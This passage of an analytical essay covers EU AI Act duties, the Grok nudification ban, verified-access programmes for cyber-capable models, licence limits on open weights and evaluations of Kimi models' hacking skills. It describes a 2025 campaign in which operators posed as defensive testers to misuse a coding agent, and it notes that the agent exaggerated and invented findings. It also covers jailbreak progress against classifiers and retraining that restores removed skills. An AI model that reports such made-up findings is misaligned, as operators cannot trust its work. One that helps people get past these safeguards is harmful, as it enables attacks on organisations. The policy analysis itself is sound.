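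A modifier often cannot find out how much computation the original model took. The limit is then a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other. This can produce odd results. If the original took 10^26 operations, a modifier could use up to about 3.3 × 10^25 before the presumption applied if the developer had published the figure, but only a tenth of that if the developer had kept it secret.

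The test is also a poor measure of danger. Engler observes that someone could make any language model "monstrous" by adapting it to posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, and this would take a tiny fraction of the original computation. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that a smaller modification had significantly changed the systemic risk. But a modifier that stays far below that figure has little reason to come forward.

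A company can also take on model duties without modifying the model. The developer usually keeps these duties, but PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* mentions an exception. If the developer clearly excludes the EU market and a European firm sells a product built on the model there anyway, the firm becomes responsible for the model too. It would then have to summarise training data it has never seen.

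### What regulators can enforce so far

The duties on models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office and national authorities also began enforcing the wider Act on that date, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, and restrict them or withdraw them from the market. It can fine a model provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

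The rules on high-risk uses take effect later. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring, a delay of 16 months, and to 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I, a delay of a year. EU lawmakers attributed the delays to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. So the American developer in the example already has to test its model, while the Lyon firm has another year before it must assess its hiring tool. Discrimination and data-protection law apply to both in the meantime.

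Some tools may be exempt for longer, because a system that its provider lawfully put on the market before the cut-off date need not meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. This exemption is poorly suited to software that runs on a model its supplier replaces every few months. If swapping the model counts as a significant change, most hiring tools will soon lose the exemption, but otherwise a firm could use it to sell a very different product.

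The AI Office also has sole responsibility for supervising most finished AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. If the American developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would supervise the Lyon firm's. This lets the model's regulator see at least some of the model's uses. But two tools that treat applicants the same way could have different regulators because of who trained the model.

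### Grok and the ban on "nudification"

Earlier in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). French prosecutors opened an investigation, and Britain's communications regulator acted under an online safety law. X blocked certain prompts in some countries. The blocks did little for the victims, because someone in a country without them could still make an image of a British woman and send it to Britain in minutes.

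Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that the usual remedies, deleting images and punishing users, cannot solve this problem. An ordinary social network hosts pictures its users made elsewhere, but Grok generated the pictures in response to simple requests. Moderators could remove an image while the same feature kept producing more. The essay concludes that regulators should control the ability to generate such images.

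EU lawmakers adopted part of this idea in the Omnibus. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's earlier bans as targeting uses and practices, not technology. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers video and audio.

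A provider breaks the ban if its app is intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if its system's design or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A general image generator can therefore violate the ban even if its provider never intended anyone to undress a photograph.

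The provider can check this without watching its users. It can ask its own system for a forbidden image a thousand times in different ways, count how often the system produces one, and compare its safeguards with the best available. It does not have to remove the underlying ability, which lawmakers expressly allowed developers to keep building. But lawmakers expect providers to correct misuse that they observe or that others report, including ways around the safeguards. A company that runs its system on its own platform can correct misuse much more easily than one that has released the model for download.

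Providers do not yet know how well a safeguard has to work. The law requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, but lawmakers also wrote that it can be enough to "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The ban on use is narrower and applies only to deployers who use a system in order to make the material, so a photographer who edits landscapes with a badly protected tool does not violate it. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A teenager who makes a nude picture of a classmate therefore falls outside this rule, though other laws, including criminal law, may apply. For private users, the AI Act relies almost entirely on the provider's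 safeguards.

In its February 2025 guidelines on the earlier bans, the European Commission already expected providers not to release systems, even general-purpose ones, that were "reasonably likely" to be used for a prohibited purpose, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). That expectation is now law for intimate images. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports. The cap for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with €2 million in turnover would pay at most €140,000.

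The AI Office would oversee Grok, because the EU has designated X a very large online platform. National authorities would usually handle small undressing apps built on someone else's model. In November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban, so the apps whose purpose is most clearly illegal may be the least likely to be punished in those countries.

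Campaigners disagreed about the ban. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, a paper for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) called for safeguards with continuous monitoring and mandatory consent from real people, but warned against endangering open-source development. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepted in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harms were real but considered the ban rushed. It said the Act already had a proper procedure for reviewing prohibited practices, and that companies could still export systems the EU had banned.

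Just Security expects similar treatment for models that write malware, among others. That would be harder, because refusing all requests to find flaws in software would block the people who fix them. By contrast, a provider can refuse nearly all requests for realistic nude images of identifiable people and inconvenience relatively few honest users, even though it cannot tell from a photograph whether the person consented.

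### Whether model duties miss the context

Engler criticised the Council's plan in 2022 because nobody can make a model safe for every use in advance. A well-designed language model might still grade essays unfairly, and good engineering does not determine whether anyone should build a particular product. The plan would also have placed burdens on models that have only trivial uses, such as recommending clothes.

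This was a strong objection to the plan Engler was discussing, which would have applied requirements designed for finished products to models, but it is weaker against the final Act. Most model providers now have to document their models and share information, which is close to what he wanted, and only the largest have to reduce risks. Those risks can arise across many products, and a firm that makes one hiring tool could do little about them.

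Engler proposed requiring developers to give the model and its documentation to any company that wanted to put it to a high-risk use. That company could then test it without limit and take full responsibility. The Lyon firm would learn more this way than by paying for each test through an API. But the developer would lose control of a valuable product and could no longer watch for misuse. Engler admitted that his proposal did nothing about malicious uses such as fake pornography and probably made them slightly worse. The Omnibus's "targeted technical access" may be a better compromise, unless providers avoid it by excluding high-risk uses.

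### Whether use duties burden small firms

The companies that build on models are often much smaller than the ones that train them. The Lyon firm may have ten employees and no lawyer, but it must produce a risk assessment, technical documentation and a quality management system for one product. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is lower than the maximum for banned practices, but it could still ruin a firm that small.

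The original Act let small and medium-sized companies submit simplified documentation. The Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger firms, so that a company does not face the full rules as soon as it grows. It also let many small and medium-sized companies run a simpler quality system, which the Act had reserved for the smallest firms. EDRi objects that the amendments as a whole weaken the Act and encourage further lobbying. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, replied in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement that the purpose was legal certainty and that the law's structure remained intact.

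The delay means that applicants will spend another year facing tools that nobody had to assess under the Act, and neither simpler forms nor clearer dates change that. A biased program does the same harm to the person it rejects whether its vendor is large or small. There is a good case for sparing small firms repeated paperwork, but a weaker one for sparing them the tests that would find the bias. Much of their difficulty comes from depending on a model they did not train, so better information from the model's provider would help them more than a shorter form.

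## Verified access to models that can find software flaws

Anthropic and OpenAI have started checking who is asking for help finding software flaws, because refusing every such request would block the people who fix the flaws. They ask customers who they are and what they plan to do, much as an exporter does when looking for red flags. They can often also watch what the customer does afterwards, which most exporters cannot do.

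### One model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic had no plans to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

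Project Glasswing gave eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model so that they could repair their software first. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic reported that within a month the partners had found over ten thousand high-severity or critical flaws.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. The company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the project could give defenders only a limited head start. It also said it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had.

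A week later Anthropic released a model of this class to everyone, saying its safeguards were robust enough, but did not explain what had changed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. Anthropic gave Glasswing members Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards.

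Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests, but said that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions never triggered them. In a short trial, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic kept this split after the June export order interrupted access to both models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that version 5.1 again had a public model, Fable, and a model for vetted partners, Mythos. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. The safeguards seem to make little difference to other users. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

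### What Anthropic asks applicants to prove

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members itself. Since October 2026, security workers have been able to apply for access to Mythos through a three-tier programme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Penetration testing, in the table below, means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
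|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating intrusions, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

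For Red Team Access, a penetration-testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with relevant certificates. It must also supply a redacted contract, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

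These documents are fairly good evidence that an applicant exists and does security work, but much weaker evidence that the applicant has permission to attack a particular network. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance, but Anthropic does not ask to see each approval. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government, and those applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems.

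Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service. Anthropic approves services in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only the finished work, along with some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. This rule prevents thousands of unverified users from gaining access through one verified company.

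### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also announced a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

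The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates the programme's two tiers to 10 August. Under Daybreak Blue, some general models refuse defensive work less often. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploits, and gives access to specialised models. Only organisations can apply for Red, and they need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most advanced specialised model.

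An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid account, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. OpenAI does not accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager. The key helps stop a thief from taking over a verified account and using its approval, which an identity check alone does not prevent.

Organisations must also accept contractual duties. OpenAI's participant terms require the customer to warrant that its answers are true, limit access to its own staff and report suspected misuse. If someone breaks the terms using the customer's credentials, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting liability to third parties. That gives an established security firm good reason to be careful, but it does little to deter a foreign intelligence service using a shell company with no assets.

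In April OpenAI's programme was more open than Anthropic's, but this is less clear now. Anthropic's Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2 and accepts individuals. According to OpenAI, the GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. An independent researcher can therefore use Anthropic's strongest public model with fewer restrictions, but not OpenAI's.

### Monitoring after approval

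Anthropic's 30-day retention and human review of flags normally apply to approved customers too. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an early application form, excluded organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic now lets organisations that already have an exemption from retention keep it for internal security work, at least until its system for storing monitoring data in the customer's own cloud is ready. Anthropic must rely more on its initial check of these customers.

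OpenAI warned in April that it might limit permissive models where it had little visibility into their use, such as under zero data retention or on another company's platform. Customers can now use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention only if they set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system of alerts that don't include content.

Safeguards still apply to approved users. Both companies warn that a classifier may block permitted work, and Anthropic forbids some activities at every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

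### Refused and delayed applicants

Neither company reports on its programme pages how many legitimate applicants it has refused. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days, and applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use that tier while waiting for a decision on a higher one.

OpenAI gives rejected individuals less recourse. Its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, and people in some regions cannot get access. OpenAI also admits that an error in its verification process led it to remove some Blue users' access. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

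AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon, but this is one favourable case from the programme's early weeks. A fair estimate of the error rate would require the companies to publish how many people apply, how many they refuse and how many of those refused later succeed on appeal or with a new application.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

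In September 2025, before either programme existed, Anthropic detected the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that had misused its coding agent. Woodward and Rogoyski say the roughly thirty targets were in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers intervened at only a few decision points, but they also had to check the model's work because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them.

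The operators' claim to be doing defensive testing was plausible, since genuine testers also look for exposed services, try passwords and move from one machine to the next. Unlike genuine testers, the operators did not have the organisations' permission.

The sustained pattern of activity eventually exposed the group. A pattern is harder to disguise than a single request, because attackers have to carry out the attack to get what they want. But a pattern takes time to appear, and some of the group's victims had already lost data by then.

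Verification would have made the campaign harder. The group would have needed a real identity, a business with a history and perhaps certified staff, and Anthropic could have asked which clients had hired it. But a state can set up a company a year in advance, recruit qualified people or steal a verified firm's account. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its requirements will not prevent all misuse. Passing verification does not prove an applicant's stated purpose, so the provider still has to compare that purpose with what the applicant does.

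### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. For example, a provider might have 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its check might catch 90 percent of those and wrongly flag 1 percent of the others.

The check catches 90 attackers and misses 10. It also flags 1 percent of 999,900 honest accounts, or 9,999. Of the 10,089 flagged accounts, fewer than 1 in 100 belong to an attacker. If the provider closed them all, it would lose about 111 honest customers for each attacker it stopped. Investigating each one for half an hour would take about 5,000 hours.

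Repeating the check can make this worse. If the provider ran it monthly and the errors were independent, about 11 percent of honest accounts would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year. Repetition would in theory also catch nearly all the attackers, but an attacker who has learned to look normal may pass every time.

The numbers improve if the provider checks only people who want the most dangerous capabilities. Suppose 10,000 accounts apply for them, including all 100 attackers:

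| | Check every account | Check only applicants | Check only applicants, with more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest accounts checked | 999,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 99 | 990 |
| Attackers caught | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Attackers missed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 48% | 8% |

In the second column, nearly half the alarms are correct, so a person can reasonably investigate each one. The provider uses the same check as before but no longer applies it to 990,000 people who never wanted to write exploits.

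The third column is probably more realistic, because honest applicants for these capabilities are security specialists, whose work looks much more like an attack than the average customer's does. A check that wrongly flags 1 percent of the public might wrongly flag 10 percent of these specialists. Even then, the provider would get far fewer false alarms from checking only applicants than from checking everyone.

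Assuming that all 100 attackers apply is also optimistic. If half of them stay with the public model, the check catches 45, misses 5 and never examines the other 50. Those 50 would still face the public model's safeguards, which must be strong enough to make that model unattractive to attackers. The Fable and Mythos split therefore depends on both the check and these safeguards working.

Restricting the check does not stop the 10 attackers who pass it. If each ran a campaign as large as the one in 2025, together they would attack about 300 organisations. The provider can reduce that number by monitoring users better after approval, or by giving each approved user only the capabilities their work requires.

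The harm from each false alarm matters as well as the number of false alarms. When Fable 5 wrongly flagged a request, the user got an answer from a weaker model, and that answer might have been good enough. A person wrongly denied Red Team Access could lose a contract. A provider can therefore tolerate many more errors in an automatic filter than in a decision about who gets access.

### Privacy

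Applicants have to give up a good deal of privacy. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* notes that OpenAI asks for extended personally identifying information. The records of the work may be more sensitive. If a bank uses Mythos to examine its payment system, the stored answers could contain a list of flaws that the bank has not yet fixed. An intruder who obtained 30 days of such records from many companies could use the flaws to attack them.

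Most people never have to apply for verified access, which is the best reply to the privacy objection. Anthropic says customers can use its general models to review code, fix known problems and sort security alerts. Checking identities only for dangerous work protects far more people's privacy than checking every account would. But it does not protect the records of people who do apply, so it could still be worth losing some monitoring to store those records under the customer's control or delete them sooner.

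### Small defenders

Project Glasswing favoured organisations whose failure would affect enormous numbers of people. That was a sensible way to share a scarce model, but it left out most of those who needed it. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced security tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that just over 200 companies and governments had access to the preview.

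Small organisations benefit when a large one fixes software they both use. A clinic that uses an ordinary web browser is safer once the browser's maker fixes its flaws and the clinic installs the update. The clinic does not get this benefit for a booking system that a local contractor wrote for it.

Anthropic has tried to help more defenders without giving them direct access to Claude Mythos 5. It argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the danger comes from letting users direct a model themselves. Its Claude Security product instead runs Mythos in the background, scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

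This is a good compromise for a small company that only wants its code repaired. It reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an attacker could upload stolen code or open-source code that other companies use. When the Mythos version launched in August, it was available only to customers with an enterprise plan, so it did not reach the smallest defenders either.

Independent penetration testers cannot apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, however good their record. Both companies could accept individuals with a long public history of reporting flaws responsibly, which would be harder to fake than a company registration. The companies would lose the protection of an employer's background checks and managed devices, but could compensate with closer monitoring.

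### Who decides

Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It calls the two providers "kingmakers", because a security company without the best models may be unable to match a competitor that has them. The providers also sell security products. Anthropic therefore has a conflict of interest when it decides whether a rival to its Claude Security product may use Mythos, even if every decision so far has been fair.

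OpenAI said in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria for access, with automated checks where possible. But it now also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves much room for judgement. Its terms also let it suspend a customer at its sole discretion.

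The providers can fairly answer that somebody has to decide who gets access, and that they know their models best and can respond within hours when someone starts using an account to attack people. The government's attempt in June to decide by nationality was much cruder. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body could eventually run large security projects like Glasswing. It could also hear appeals from refused applicants, while the provider kept the power to suspend an account in an emergency.

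A law could require providers to publish their criteria, report how many applicants they refuse, and give reasons for each refusal. Detailed reasons could help attackers, because one who learns that a client reference looked false will submit a better one next time. The provider could give the applicant a general reason and show the full file to the appeal body.

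## Models that anyone can download

A provider can check applicants and suspend accounts only while its model runs on computers that the provider or a cooperative host controls. It cannot take back published weights, but before publication it can attach conditions to the download or make the model less dangerous.

### Licences that restrict use

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, proposed putting conditions on use into the licence, the contract under which a developer lets others use its work. A behavioural-use licence lets people copy and adapt a model but forbids certain uses. One of their examples is a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States. Its licence would forbid forecasts for anywhere else, because a wrong storm alert could lead to deaths. A developer can impose this kind of use-based obligation without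 waiting for legislation.

They warned developers to consider how to detect violations. A developer that runs its software on its own servers can cut off a customer who breaks the terms, but one that has given the software away must rely on the threat of legal action. They suggested annual audits or regular reports from licensees, which might work for a dozen companies but not for a million anonymous downloads.

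They also expected many organisations to enforce the terms on themselves, because corporate lawyers review software licences to avoid expensive lawsuits. That is probably the main benefit of these licences, which restrain firms with lawyers and assets much more than they restrain criminals.

Most open models carry no such terms. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, analysed 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Of the almost 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1 percent had behavioural-use licences and 61.5 percent had ordinary open-source licences, which allow any use. An earlier study had put the behavioural-use share above 20 percent, so that share may be falling, though the two counts may not be comparable. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released its later R1 model under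 the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions.

McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking whether people keep to the terms as "severely lacking". Existing software can find licensed code in a product but is much worse at detecting what the product is for. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. An independent developer found the connection within hours in Cursor's API responses, according to *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*. Moonshot said it had authorised the arrangement, so this was not a case of misuse. The discovery revealed which model Cursor was using, but it would not have shown whether a customer was writing accounting software or malware with it.

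### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's terms for its open-weight Llama models prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Pomfret and Pang (2024) report in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that six Chinese researchers nevertheless built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. Two of their three institutions belonged to the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogue records to process intelligence and answer questions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

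Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized", but Pomfret and Pang point out that Meta had few ways to enforce its terms because the models were public.

ChatBIT may have had little military value. The researchers did not say whether anyone was using it, and a Meta vice president called its training records "a drop in the ocean", though Meta had an interest in playing the project down. The case is better evidence about the licence's effect. Researchers at military institutes put their names on a paper that identified the model they were forbidden to use, so they evidently did not expect the ban to cause them trouble. Reporters learned of the project from that paper, and Meta might never have known about it if the institutes had published nothing.

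In November 2024, days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, so its ban on military use came to depend partly on who the user was. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described enforcement as a challenge the following July.

The ban also matters less than it did, because a Chinese military researcher has little need for Llama today. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models but that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead. Some Chinese developers impose their own conditions. Moonshot, for example, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

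### Why providers have not sued

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) reported that providers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms of use. There seems to have been no such case since.

Contractor and colleagues expected developers to enforce license terms by suing for breach of contract or infringement of intellectual property. Henderson and Lemley think the terms are legally weak. They argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights, which a court could see as purely functional. If the provider owns no rights in the weights, it is unclear what it is licensing. The provider could still claim breach of contract, but federal copyright law may override a contract that tries to create a right similar to copyright under state law. A contract also generally binds only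 those who agreed to it, and people can get the weights from someone other than the provider.

Henderson and Lemley only partly regret this, since use terms can also discourage honest research and suppress competition. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are unlawful. A statute would bind people who never accepted a licence and have a democratic basis that a company's terms lack. But it would not solve the detection problem, because the police, like the provider, cannot see what a model is doing on a private computer.

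### What Kimi K3 could do

Since nobody can reliably control how people use a downloaded model, its abilities at the time of release matter more. Moonshot made its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 available on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights for download by 27 July. In the meantime, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking skills. CAISI published the results on 23 July (CAISI, 2026).

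The first test measured how well K3 could turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. But K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

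The second test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network on its own if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and was deliberately built with a route through it, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a well-defended bank. But an attacker who runs K3 privately can keep trying, since no provider will suspend the account. If each attempt succeeded one time in ten, 22 independent attempts would give about a 90 percent chance of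 at least one success. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of that rate, and a real victim might notice the failed attempts.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. For a criminal, the gap between K3 and its closed rivals may therefore be smaller than it was in the tests.

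The Decoder reports that before these tests, UK AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. UK AISI had tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on separate skills and on simulated networks. If the estimate is right, checks on who may use a powerful hosted model give defenders only a few months before a similar model is available to everyone.

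### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the decision to growing fears of AI-powered attacks. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The company also trained a version without the cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

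| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5% |

The cuts doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3 did. Without the cuts, it would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, and the cuts prevented only a sixth of that gain.

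How Moonshot made the model may be part of the explanation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training. Leaving hacking material out of the extra training would not remove what K3 had already learned. The extra training also made the model better at programming, which probably made it better at breaking software too.

Moonshot still deserves some credit for accepting and publishing a lower score on a skill that many security customers want. But the figures come from its own test, and they do not measure how easily someone could train the skill back into the model.

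### How long a removal lasts

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues studied that problem for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text about dangerous biological topics out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of material, over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, which typically fail within a few dozen steps. The filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

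This is encouraging, but the attack used little computation. It took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. One H100 running at 40 percent of its maximum speed could perform that many in about nine hours. A government or a wealthy criminal group could buy thousands of times more computation. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so an attacker might connect one to a search tool.

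Filtering probably works less well for hacking. A developer can leave out specialised papers on dangerous viruses and still have a model that is good at most of biology. Knowledge of how programs fail is much harder to leave out, because programmers need it to write good code. Williams and colleagues add that someone who adapts a model can unintentionally make it more dangerous by improving a legitimate ability that also has harmful uses. For example, a company that fine-tunes K3.1 Pro to repair software might restore some of the lost hacking skill.

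Ansari concludes that fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, while controls on an outside platform can survive it. Henderson and Lemley also accept that no current method reliably prevents harmful changes to published weights, though researchers are looking for ways to make such changes harder. This would still help against amateurs, who may be numerous.

### Risk beyond existing tools

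The danger of releasing a model depends on what attackers already have. A common approach is to estimate the added risk, which is the expected harm if the developer releases the model minus the expected harm if it does not. If attackers can already download something just as good, the added risk may be close to zero.

Moonshot seems to have reasoned this way. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored 4.8 points above DeepSeek's model, but the released version scores 4.7 points below it. An attacker who wants the model that scores best on this test will choose DeepSeek's. The cuts may therefore have achieved Moonshot's stated aim but done very little to reduce the total danger.

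A weaker model can still add some risk if it succeeds where the stronger one fails. If the two models' failures were unrelated, an attacker who tried both would fail on about 2.7 percent of tasks (0.143 × 0.19), instead of 14.3 percent with DeepSeek's model alone. The attacker's real gain is probably much smaller, because a task that one model fails is likely to be hard for the other. A regulator could measure the gain by giving both models the same tasks.

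A bigger problem is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If every developer may go four points beyond the best existing open model, five releases can add 20 points, although no single release adds much. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent this, but it would bind only developers within the regulator's reach, and users could download a similar model from elsewhere. China's proposed export rules would not prevent such downloads, since they would license open-source releases automatically.

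The comparison should also leave out hosted models that are just as capable. Their providers can suspend an attacker's account or repair a safeguard, so publishing equally capable weights can still add a good deal of risk.

### The benefits of openness

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that openly available AI can do great good, citing AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins. Businesses benefit too. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor and the delivery company DoorDash use Kimi models, and that the American AI company Thinking Machines used one to generate early training data for a model of its own.

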